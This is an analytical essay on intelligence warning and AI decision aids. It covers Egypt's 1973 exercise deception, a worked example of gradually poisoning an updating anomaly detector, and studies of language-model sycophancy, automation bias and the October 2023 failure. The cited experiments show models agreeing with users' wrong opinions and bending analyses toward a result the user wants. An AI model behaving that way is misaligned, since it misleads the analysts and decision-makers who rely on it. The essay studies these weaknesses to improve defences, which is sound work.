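Egypt announced that the Tahrir 41 exercise would run from 1 to 7 October. It had mobilised about 140,000 reservists on 27 September, and on 4 October it released many of them, as it would at the end of a routine call-up. The release did little to weaken its front-line units because they consisted mainly of regular soldiers. Over the preceding weeks, convoys had carried bridging equipment to the canal, left some of it hidden there, and driven back west.

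Until the morning of the attack, Israeli lookouts could see Egyptian soldiers swimming and fishing in the canal. Few of the soldiers were pretending, because most did not know that war was coming. Israel later questioned some 4,000 prisoners and found that 95 per cent had learned of the war on the day it began. A camera pointed at the soldiers would have recorded men behaving as they normally did on an exercise, because that is what they thought it was.

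Some of the evidence was much harder to square with an exercise, but military intelligence found an explanation for most of it.

| Evidence | How military intelligence treated it |
|---|---|
| An Egyptian deployment of unprecedented size | An exercise like those of earlier years |
| 850 Syrian tanks near the front, up from 250 about six months before | Syrian fear of an Israeli attack after an air battle on 13 September |
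| A personal warning from King Hussein of Jordan on 25 September | Too vague, and probably guesswork |
| Soviet aircraft evacuating advisers' families on 5 October | Some concern, but no change to the estimate |

On 5 October, the estimate was still that war had a "low probability". Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and Elazar, the chief of staff, were uneasy but accepted the estimate. They believed that taps on Arab communication lines, which they called the "special means", would warn them in time, according to The Forward's *In the trenches panic and disillusionment*. Dayan and Meir did not know that the taps were off. One had fallen into Egyptian hands a few months earlier, and officials had given Zeira sole authority to activate the rest because they worried about exposing them, The Wilson Quarterly (2014) reports from Bar-Joseph's research.

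Sources disagree about how much of the surprise in 1973 was due to conditioning. The Agranat Commission found that analysts explained the Egyptian deployment by its resemblance to past exercises. *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) quotes an American review from that December, which called the available intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". But Rezk's *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'* argues that British and American analysts understood Sadat's intentions well and misjudged the ability of the Egyptian army. *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, in The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, attributes the main error to political leaders who thought even the worst case would be bearable.

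The exercises also cannot explain why Israel dismissed King Hussein's warning or misread Syria. They provided an innocent explanation for the activity at the canal, and Israel was content with it because of the conception and its low opinion of the Arab armies.

### The same pattern in a detector that updates

Suppose an anomaly detector gives military activity near a border a score. It compares each new score with a baseline and raises an alert when the score is more than 15 above it. To keep up with gradual change, it then revises the baseline:

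new baseline = 0.8 × old baseline + 0.2 × latest observation

The baseline starts at 10. The neighbour holds five exercises, each scoring 40, and then mobilises for a real attack, which scores 45.

| Event | Activity | Baseline beforehand | Excess | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise 1 | 40 | 10.0 | 30.0 | Yes |
| Exercise 2 | 40 | 16.0 | 24.0 | Yes |
| Exercise 3 | 40 | 20.8 | 19.2 | Yes |
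| Exercise 4 | 40 | 24.6 | 15.4 | Yes |
| Exercise 5 | 40 | 27.7 | 12.3 | No |
| Mobilisation | 45 | 30.2 | 14.8 | No |

The mobilisation is the largest movement the detector has recorded, but it triggers no alert. Each exercise closes a fifth of the gap between the baseline and 40, so after n exercises the baseline is 40 − 30 × 0.8ⁿ. An adversary who knew the rule could work out that five exercises were enough to prevent an alert.

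The example assumes that the detector records nothing between exercises, as it might if it compared each autumn only with earlier autumns. If it also took one quiet reading of 10 after every exercise, the baseline before the next exercise would never rise above about 23.3, and the mobilisation would trigger an alert. To raise the baseline enough to avoid an alert, the neighbour would also have to keep activity high between exercises, for example by leaving guns and bridges at the front, as Egypt did after May 1973.

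Developers could keep the baseline fixed, but *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) explains that operators need to retrain most detectors regularly because their surroundings change. Retraining also allows "poisoning", in which an attacker feeds a model data that teaches it to accept something harmful as normal. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studies gradual poisoning in industrial control systems. The attacker corrupts a sensor's readings a little at a time, and each change the detector accepts makes the next one look less unusual.

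That research assumes an attacker who knows the detector's learned settings and retraining schedule. A foreign army would rarely know so much about a secret warning system. It would also have to pay for real exercises, perhaps two a year, whereas an attacker inside a computer network can send as much false data as the network will carry. But the army does not need to break into anything. It controls the activity that satellites photograph, so it can shape the model's data even if every image is accurate.

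How much past data a detector uses also matters. If it averaged all its past data and had 100 quiet readings of 10, five exercises would raise its baseline only to 11.4, and the neighbour would need to hold 200 before the detector missed a mobilisation of 45. The detector would be just as slow to stop flagging a harmless new garrison. This is relevant to warning systems because Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that the models in their plan be "continuously retrained".

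An adversary can corrupt aids that read text in a different way, by planting stories. Egypt's deception team released stories about poor maintenance and a lack of weapons, expecting Israel to collect them. In March 1973 the Israeli newspaper Maariv quoted a Washington Post correspondent whose Egyptian sources described their country's air defences as wide open. A language model summarising the press that month might have counted the two newspapers as two sources for a claim that came from Cairo. The claim was also partly true, because the army had been in a bad state after Sadat expelled his Soviet advisers in 1972. It recovered as the war approached, so a model that gave old reports too much weight would have reinforced the deception.

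### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is a fixed reference period. If the baseline in the example stays at 10, every score above 25 triggers an alert. The detector then catches the mobilisation, but it also raises false alarms for all five exercises. That is only one more false alarm than the updating detector raised, but the fixed detector would raise another at every later exercise, while the updating detector would raise none. With two exercises a year, the fixed detector would raise 20 false alarms in ten years, and people may start ignoring its alerts long before then.

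Updating the baseline more slowly is a compromise. Giving the latest observation a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.2 means the neighbour needs 11 exercises rather than five to make its preparations look routine. The model could also exclude unexplained readings from the baseline until an analyst has cleared them, but if the analyst clears each exercise as harmless, the baseline rises as before.

A better defence is to look for indicators that an adversary does not control or would struggle to fake repeatedly. In the earlier example of 200 quiet mobilisations, stocks of blood were a useful sign because harmless mobilisations rarely included them. An adversary could spoil this indicator by taking blood stocks on half its exercises. Their presence would then put the probability of an attack at about 0.4 per cent instead of 9, and would no longer be useful to the analyst.

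Israel had two such indicators on 5 October 1973. Egypt's national airline was moving its aircraft out of Cairo to Libya, and the Soviet Union was flying families home, an evacuation that Sadat had not wanted and later complained about bitterly. Such indicators come late because states put off expensive steps until they are nearly ready. Both of these appeared about a day before the war, but Israel needed two days' warning. Copple gives the more recent example of the field hospitals that Russia set up near the Ukrainian border only days before invading in 2022.

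Deception is also harder when the target has several independent sources. If a deception has a 30 per cent chance of fooling each of three sources, and their errors are unrelated, it has a less than 3 per cent chance of fooling them all. If all three rely on the same announcement of an exercise, that chance is 30 per cent. In 1973 the CIA relied mostly on Israeli estimates of the likelihood of war, Bar-Joseph notes, so it did not give Israel a fully independent second opinion. On 4 October the CIA's Middle East expert also thought Egypt was exercising as it had in the previous two years, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. Within Israel, only military intelligence evaluated intelligence, which was part of the reason the country later set up a devil's-advocate unit.

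Decision aids are independent only if they use different data as well as different software. If two models learn from images of the same parade ground, a deception staged there will fool both. Separate collection is expensive, and independent sources will often disagree, so someone has to decide between them.

The last defence is to check for expected activity that is absent. As Japan's carriers sailed for Pearl Harbor, they kept radio silence while stations on land sent false traffic. Edwin Layton, an American naval officer, took the silence to mean that the carriers were still in home waters, because carriers used their radios differently in port than at sea. A system that tracked when each ship was last heard from could at least have shown how long the carriers had been silent. In May 1973, the guns and bridges did not return to their garrisons as expected.

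This check has two weaknesses. As with the gaps in the photographs of Cuba, the absence of a signal means little without a record of when each sensor was working. The check also depends on looking for the right signs. Zeira was looking for activity at Egyptian airfields, and finding none reassured him only because he had the wrong plan in mind.

### Is a model easier to condition than a person?

A simple updating detector is probably easier to condition than an experienced analyst if the adversary knows roughly how it works, because the detector takes no account of why activity rose. An analyst can reason that an exercise is excellent cover for an attack. Israeli analysts had a recent example, because the Soviet Union had disguised its preparations to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968 as manoeuvres. A language model could produce the same argument from its training data. This comparison of models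 and analysts is a judgement, because no experiment has tested both on a long run of exercises that ends in an attack.

The Israeli analysts had this knowledge and still accepted that the preparations were an exercise, though some individuals resisted. Zussia Keniezer, who ran the Jordan desk in military intelligence, took King Hussein's warning to mean war with both Egypt and Syria, and Shalev called him an alarmist. Running several copies of a detector would not produce this kind of disagreement, because the copies share the same errors.

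Conditioning is much easier to find and reverse in a detector than in a person. The detector's operators can plot its baseline over several years, see that it has tripled, and rerun the latest readings against the old baseline in minutes. Nobody can check and reset a general's confidence this way, and Zeira's correct estimate in May made his October one harder to question.

A detector would also have flagged some of what mattered in 1973, such as the rise from 250 to 850 Syrian tanks, which would stand out against almost any baseline. But military intelligence had noticed the rise too, and the alert would have gone to the same people, who already had an explanation. The detector and the staff together could do worse than either alone. Staff who dismiss the first four alerts in the example as exercises will be right each time, and when the alerts stop, they may take the silence as confirmation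 of their view.

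## Do the aids confirm what analysts already believe?

The staff in the last example had an explanation ready before the detector raised its first alert. The problem is worse with some aids because their answers come partly from the analysts who use them. Those analysts may have written the records that trained the aid, worded the question so that one answer was likely, or told the aid their view before asking. If they then treat the answer as a second opinion, they become more confident without having learned anything.

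### Counting one opinion twice

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a military build-up will end in an attack at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. An aid then classifies the build-up as an exercise. The analyst thinks this result is five times as likely for an exercise as for real preparations, so Bayes' rule lowers the odds to 1 to 95, or about 1 per cent.

The calculation is correct only if the aid's answer did not depend on the analyst's view. An aid that merely repeated that view would have answered "exercise" whatever the neighbour was planning, so its answer carries no information and the estimate should stay at 5 per cent. The error compounds if the analyst asks again the next day and makes the same adjustment. The estimate then falls to 0.2 per cent, far below the 1 per cent alert threshold in the earlier examples, although the analyst has learned nothing more about the neighbour.

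Real aids will mostly fall between these extremes. Suppose an aid repeats the analyst's view half the time and gives an independent answer the other half. The independent answer is "exercise" for 75 per cent of exercises and 15 per cent of real preparations. The table shows how the analyst should revise their 5 per cent estimate.

| Aid | If the answer is "exercise" | If the answer is "attack" |
|---|---|---|
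| Fully independent | 1.0% | 15% |
| Repeats the analyst's view half the time | 3.3% | 15% |
| Always repeats the analyst's view | 5.0% | Cannot happen |

A tendency to agree makes agreement less informative, but a contradiction keeps its full weight, because echoing the analyst could not have produced it.

An aid with no such tendency can still lead to double counting if it and the analyst rely on the same 40 reports. Its answer may then be a good check on the analyst's reasoning, but it adds no evidence about the neighbour. Numerical estimates can be double counted too. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes tests in which the prompts included prediction-market prices, and most models' forecasts stayed close to those prices. That is sensible when the market is well informed, but an office that put its own estimate in the prompt would probably get a similar number back, and averaging the two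 would count the office's opinion twice.

### Training labels and the wording of questions

If an intelligence service trains a classifier on 20 years of its own assessments, the classifier learns to reproduce what the service would have concluded, including its mistakes. Its developers may report 95 per cent accuracy on examples they held back from training, but if the labels on those examples came from the same assessments, the figure measures agreement with the service. For example, Israel would probably have recorded the Egyptian build-up of spring 1973 as an exercise that its military intelligence had judged correctly, whatever Sadat had intended.

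Finished reports also leave out much of the doubt behind them. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered, and the biases of the sources, are not passed on with the document. A model trained on such documents therefore learns from conclusions that look more settled than they were. The article proposes keeping a searchable log of each step in the analysis, which AI tools now make practical.

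Labelling each case by what happened, instead of what the service thought at the time, removes many of the errors, but it doesn't help with attacks that an adversary prepared and then called off. Labelling by software can also pass one model's errors on to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. How much these problems distort a real warning system is unknown, because services don't publish their labels.

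The wording of a question can also carry an assumption, as the models' forecasts on the eve of the Iran war suggested. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, measured a cruder version of this effect. They invented price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, and built in a price rise that averaged 4.17 per cent across departments by the end of the period. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, analysed the records by writing and running code. In one version of the request, the user wanted to "determine" whether prices rose after a merger; in the others, the user wanted to "show" that they rose, or that they did not. Each model answered each version 15 or 30 times.

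The estimates that changed most often came from the models that were most accurate under the neutral request. When the user wanted to show that prices had not risen, the estimates from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply towards zero. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can run many defensible analyses has more ways to reach the result the user wants.

Their measure may exaggerate the contrast between strong and weak models, because it divides the fall in the estimate by the neutral estimate. A drop of two percentage points counts as a 100 per cent fall for an accurate model that started at 2 per cent, but as a 20 per cent fall for an inaccurate one that started at 10 per cent. "I want to show" is also close to an instruction, and the person who typed it knows what the model was asked to do. People who later receive the finished analysis without the request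 are at greater risk. They see proper statistical methods and a small estimate, and cannot tell that the opposite request would have produced a larger one unless somebody has tried it.

A warning officer would seldom ask an aid to show that a build-up is harmless. A more natural question is "What is the purpose of this exercise?", which also assumes that the build-up is harmless. Allen and Peterson did not test questions of this kind, so the size of the effect for them is uncertain.

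### Sycophancy in recent models

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed, and it can distort the answer even to a neutral question. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models from seven families multiple-choice questions, each with an incorrect opinion from the user. Batista and Griffiths (2026) report in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that the models agreed with the incorrect opinion 63.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. Some of those answers would have been wrong even without the user's opinion.

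An opinion is also evidence, so ignoring it would be a mistake too. *BASIL* (2025) allows for this by comparing how far models' probabilities move when the user holds a belief with how far they move when a third party holds it. They moved further for the user, which is hard to justify because nothing indicated that the user was better informed.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested which ways of stating an opinion most affect a model's answers. They put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Each question came with no opinion, a correct opinion or an incorrect one, and the opinions appeared in 21 phrasings. Every model was least accurate when the user was wrong. The most damaging phrasing was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered accuracy from 57 to 28 per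 cent. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points, the next largest drop. Whether users called themselves experts made little difference.

Intelligence services often write "we assess", so this effect looks alarming for an analyst who pastes a draft into an assistant. But part of it may come from the odd question "What do we think?", since a model that takes it literally should report what the group thinks. Seo and colleagues also tried "we think" followed by "What do you think the answer is?", which is closer to a pasted draft, and the drop was no more than 16 points. Larger models adopted fewer wrong opinions than small ones, but they were no better at recovering from their own errors.

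The pattern is somewhat different for questions with no right answer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as whether Luna is the better name for a cat. Adding a statement such as "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement by 24 points on average and increased it in all but one model. Newer models tended to agree less when the user ended the sentence with "right?", which raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5-Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Parikh warns against reading this as a cure, because models that resisted "right?" still agreed with the same preference when the user stated it plainly. A developer who tested only with "right?" could easily miss the problem.

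The two studies disagree about hedging. Seo and colleagues found "I am not very sure" the least persuasive phrasing, but in Parikh's test a tentative "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" from 103 of the 106 models. One reason may be that it is easy to agree that Luna is "maybe" the better name when both names are fine. Warning questions fall somewhere between the two studies' questions, because they have a right answer that nobody can look up yet. It is safer for analysts to leave their opinion out, since it is unclear whether sounding unsure will produce a more independent answer.

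Wording changed the answers even to Parikh's neutral questions. Models answered "yes" to 48 per cent of them when the question mentioned one option and to 31 per cent when it mentioned both. If that carries over to warning, models will agree more often when asked "Is this an exercise?" than when the question also mentions the possibility of an attack.

Some of this tendency comes from the later stages of training, when developers adjust a model according to which of two answers people prefer. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a user's stated preference rose from 19 to 42 points at that stage. More training can presumably reduce the effect, but developers may overcorrect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) presents preliminary evidence from open models that suppressing a user's influence can make a model less reliable if it also stops responding to good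 evidence. If an analyst writes "I think this is real, because they have moved blood supplies forward", the model should give little weight to the opinion but a great deal to the reason.

These experiments show that the tendency is widespread, including in models from 2026. But none of them involved a military threat, and most used short answers to single questions, so they don't measure by how many percentage points an analyst's stated view would shift a forecast of war.

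### How readily people accept an answer

Even a fully independent aid can do harm if its readers accept too much of what it produces. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Erskine and Miller expect it to affect decisions about war, and think fluent language will make it worse because leaders may mistake the output for careful reasoning. Pfaff (2026) similarly warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal, that analysts may give too much weight to assessments that sound authoritative. These are expert expectations, and the experimental results are more mixed.

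Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an adviser then gave a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

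People switched their answers after 23 per cent of the recommendations. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a little knowledge making people overconfident. However, the differences are modest, and switching does not by itself show bias, because much of the advice was right. In the practice rounds, people averaged 2.65 correct answers on five two-way choices, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

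In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Every row of the table except the first covers the easier rounds.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
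| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI advice was correct, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were better at the task, which would make anyone less dependent on advice, but the gap remains in the third row's estimates, which adjust for practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been tested. They switched after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from well-tested advisers and 4.6 per cent of those from the others, whereas the civilians treated the two almost alike. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI may explain this, but they could not test that explanation. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had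 become familiar.

Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as a measure of algorithm aversion, meaning unjustified distrust of a machine. Judging by the number of rounds, though, it appears to include people who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right, so it is weak evidence of distrust. Distrust can still be deadly. By their account, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

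For strategic surprise, the more worrying form of automation bias is failing to act because the aid raised no alert. Neither experiment measured this, because participants could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. A warning aid will usually look very accurate because there is almost never an attack for it to miss.

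Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial on working intelligence analysts, so the cadets are the nearest substitute. Analysts have weeks rather than seconds to make a judgement and can consult colleagues. But they cannot check an adversary's intentions against a picture of the correct answer, as the cadets could with a wing.

### Many offices, one model

An institution can count one opinion several times even if all its analysts are careful. Suppose five offices consult the same model about a military build-up, and each reports "exercise" as its own assessment. A coordinator who treated the reports as independent, each favouring an exercise five to one, would lower the estimated chance of an attack from 5 per cent to about 1 in 59,000. If all five reports rest on a single answer from the model, the estimate should fall only to 1 per cent, and it should not fall at all if that answer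 echoed what the offices already thought.

American agencies already share some of these tools. The CIA's Open Source Enterprise developed OSIRIS, a platform that uses a language model to condense large volumes of public information, and the Aspen Institute (2024) reports that other agencies have broad access to it. There are also few suppliers. Erskine and Miller note that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all agreed in late 2024 to provide models to American government agencies through defence companies. Two offices that use different products may still rely on the same underlying model.

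Buying models from several suppliers helps less than the number of models would suggest. By a standard formula, n equally accurate estimates whose errors have a correlation of r are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At 0.62, the average correlation for the newer Polymarket questions discussed earlier, five models are worth about 1.4 independent ones. This is only a rough guide, because models also go wrong together on events that no forecaster could have foreseen. Even so, a coordinator should probably give agreement among five models only a little more weight than one model's answer.

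People can spread the error further by sharing text. Pfaff warns that analysts who share work based on AI output may perpetuate an illusion of understanding. A sentence from an AI summary can be copied into a desk officer's note, then a briefing, then another office's draft. The coordinator then has three documents by different people and cannot tell that they drew on the same summary unless each author recorded the source.

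When someone finds an error in a shared model, every office can learn of it at once, and a small office gets an assistant it could not have afforded alone. The danger is that analysts will count the model's answers to different offices as separate evidence.

### When an aid changes someone's mind

The same technology can also weaken a false belief. Batista and Griffiths tested when it does so with a puzzle in which people see three numbers and try to work out the rule behind them. The numbers were 2, 4 and 6, and the rule was that all three must be even. Many people's first guess would be that the numbers go up by two. If a chatbot then offers 8, 10 and 12, the example fits both rules, so it can make the person more confident without helping them work out which is right. An example such as 2, 8 and 14 would show that the guess was wrong.

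They also show mathematically that confirming examples can mislead a perfectly rational person. The person forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells the chatbot about it. If the chatbot draws its examples from that hypothesis instead of from the world, and the person does not know this, repeated examples make the person surer of the hypothesis. Yet the average belief in each hypothesis does not change across everyone who began with the same evidence, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

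In the experiment, 557 people made three guesses while talking to a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The table shows how their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed between the first guess and the last.

| Chatbot's behaviour | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Default, with no instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chose examples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
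| Chose examples that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave random examples that fitted the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Random examples, which did not depend on the guess, worked best. Deliberate contradiction helped less, and the small difference between contradicting and confirming could be due to chance. People in the random group were more likely to drop out before giving a final confidence rating, so the size of the fall in confidence is uncertain, but confidence very probably did fall.

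A warning office could come closest to this by having the aid retrieve past build-ups by a fixed rule before anyone gives it their view of the present one. An analyst who then asks for possible explanations may get some that the office had not considered. If the analyst first writes that the build-up looks like an exercise, the aid is more likely to return past exercises. The CIA's planned "coworkers" will often receive the analyst's view first, because an analyst who is drafting a key judgement has usually already formed one.

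The user's knowledge of AI also matters. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done poorly in practice rounds and then changed an answer on an algorithm's advice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes corrected a mistake and half introduced one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent of the changes corrected a mistake.

Aids that create doubt have an advantage in the number puzzle, because 2, 4 and 6 suggest the wrong rule and most people needed to abandon their first guess. But most military build-ups are exercises, so an aid that always argued against "exercise" would usually be wrong, and analysts would soon learn to ignore it.

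## Was the warning missed or disbelieved? Ukraine 2022, Israel 2023 and Iran 2026

Betts and Brenner argue that leaders often have good evidence of a coming attack but refuse to believe it. If that is how most surprises happen, aids that detect preparations sooner will change little.

Suppose a warning staff detects 80 per cent of coming attacks and leaders act on a quarter of its warnings, so the state is ready for 20 per cent of attacks. An aid that detected every attack would raise this to only 25 per cent, while persuading leaders to act on half the warnings would raise it to 40 per cent. If the staff instead detects 20 per cent of attacks and leaders act on 90 per cent of its warnings, the state is ready for 18 per cent of attacks, and such an aid would raise this to 90 per cent.

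It is hard to judge from past surprises whether warnings were missed or disbelieved, because hindsight makes them look clearer than they were. Detection and belief also affect each other, because leaders find a specific, well-sourced warning easier to believe than a vague one.

### The plan that Israel had

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had known of an invasion plan since 2018 and obtained a much more detailed version in 2022. Israeli officers called it "Jericho Wall".

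Hamas's plan went well beyond the worst case that the army's Southern Command had prepared for, in which a few dozen attackers would cross at six to eight points. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought Hamas was using it as a guide for building up its forces, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. A Southern Command document from November 2022 had about 60 pages, with one page on a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid". Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) in January 2023, has said he learned of the plan only after the attack.

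A few junior people took the threat seriously. The best known is "V.", a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, who had followed Hamas's drills and conversations. Shortly before the attack, she warned by email that this was "no longer a plan only on paper" (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*). The Gaza Division's intelligence officer had told her the scenario was "completely imaginary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*.

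Soldiers who watched the border through cameras, most of them young female conscripts, also reported unusual activity. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Geist Pinfold, 2025) describes one observer who wrote three reports on training close to the fence. Others saw Hamas fighters practise attacks on mock-ups of tanks and border posts. More senior officers concluded that Hamas was keeping up its fighters' skills and morale.

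These dismissals rested on the belief that Israel had deterred Hamas. Some evidence supported it, since Hamas had stayed out of Israel's fighting with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another Gaza group, in August 2022 and May 2023. Israeli intelligence now thinks Hamas deliberately encouraged this belief. Against that explanation, the Jerusalem Post notes that Hamas had also stayed out of fighting in 2019 and then fought Israel in 2021.

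V.'s warnings also had a weakness, because she never came close to saying when Hamas would attack and had been warning since 2022 without an invasion. According to The Jerusalem Post, documents and prisoners captured during the war revealed that Hamas had nearly invaded in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. Ynetnews describes at least two near-invasions, in the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. IDF intelligence had warned of possible danger in April 2023, and when nothing happened, officers dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

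### The night before the attack

The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, published a summary of its own inquiry in March 2025. The table draws on the account in Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) and on two Ynetnews reports about IDF inquiries, *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* and *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*.

| Time | What happened | How officials responded |
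|---|---|---|
| From the evening of 5 October | Phones in Gaza gradually activated 45 SIM cards | Dismissed the sign because a similar number had appeared a year earlier |
| 6 October | The border was unusually quiet after a summer of Friday riots | Took the quiet as reassuring |
| 1:00 a.m., 7 October | The Shin Bet reported emergency preparations by Hamas, along with signs of restraint | Judged that Hamas did not want to escalate |
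| 2:30 a.m. | The head of the IDF's Operations Division first heard of suspicious activity | Did not declare an emergency until hours later |
| 3:03 a.m. | The Shin Bet told other agencies that the signs could point to "Hamas offensive activity" | Did not raise the alert for troops on the border |
| 4:30 a.m. | The head of the Shin Bet briefed his deputies | Sent a small team south |

The attack began at about 6:30. Military Intelligence and Southern Command had received at least five warning signs overnight, including suspicious movements by Hamas's rocket forces. Officials explained each one separately, usually by pointing to similar past incidents. They also thought Hamas might be bracing for Israeli assassinations, because details of a cabinet discussion on the subject had leaked.

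The precedent that reassured officials about the SIM cards may have misled them. If Hamas did come close to invading in October 2022, the activations that autumn could have been part of its preparations. This is an inference from two separate accounts, and the Ynetnews report mentions only the near-invasions in spring.

### What the inquiries found

The IDF published its main inquiries in February 2025. A committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, then reviewed them and found many inadequate, Fabian reports in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel*. The original inquiries had not examined how the army handled "Jericho Wall", and in November 2025 the IDF gave that task to a panel led by another retired general, Roni Numa.

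Turgeman's committee surveyed 25 inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. It concluded that the information Israel already had "could and should have led to an alert", as JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* quotes the official summary. Israel National News lists the committee's six main causes:

- a mistaken conception of the threat from Hamas
- poor understanding of the threat by intelligence, and too little warning
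- failure to deal with "Jericho Wall"
- a flawed organisational and operational culture
- a gap between the threats the army had defined and its preparations for them
- poor decisions and deployment on the night of the attack

The inquiry into the last night also found a serious gap in intelligence collection. As a matter of policy, Unit 8200 had concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and did not actively monitor lower-ranking commanders and fighters. It had no location data from their phones and radios, even while thousands of these devices were operating inside Israel. Hamas had also kept the attack secret from ordinary fighters until a couple of hours beforehand.

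These findings are compatible if we distinguish strategic from tactical warning. Israel had ample material for a strategic warning that Hamas was preparing a large invasion, but officers disbelieved it. Israel had only ambiguous signs for a tactical warning of an attack that morning, partly because it was not listening to the right people.

Much of the disbelief was below the level of the leaders, so it is also too simple to say that leaders disbelieved the warning. A lieutenant colonel rejected V.'s analysis, and Halevi says that nobody told him about the plan. Accounts differ on whether politicians knew. Jones and Geist Pinfold found no evidence that anyone had told them, while Ynetnews later reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu heard about the early version in 2018. His office has complained that the head of the Shin Bet did not wake him on the night of the attack.

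Politicians may still have influenced what officers were willing to believe. Hanauer and Connell blame civilian leaders for moving intelligence resources away from Gaza, and Jones and Geist Pinfold argue that the agencies deferred to Netanyahu's policy of containing Hamas. Stein (2024) also partly blames leaders' worldviews and political priorities. The official inquiries are weakest on this question because the army and the Shin Bet were mainly investigating themselves. On 25 November 2026 parliament voted 65 to 50 for an independent state commission, but this was the first of four votes the bill needs, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli opposition advances October 7 attack probe opposed by Netanyahu* (2026).

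### Did AI weaken Unit 8200?

The strongest accusations against AI come from a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald. Two former senior commanders told the newspaper that the intense focus on AI was a significant reason for the surprise, and one of them called Unit 8200 "an AI factory".

The investigation describes several ways this could have happened. Under Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, the unit cut Arabic specialists and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By October 2023, 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Low-level analysts could once take a warning directly to senior commanders, but former officers said this "culture of warning" had eroded. An internal audit found that some systems for processing Arabic did not recognise important slang. Reports to senior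 leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person.

Sariel declined to comment. He had written in a book that AI could replace 80 per cent of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years, which is consistent with the accusation that he undervalued them. But most of the former officers are unnamed, so readers cannot tell whether any of them had opposed the changes or lost a job because of them.

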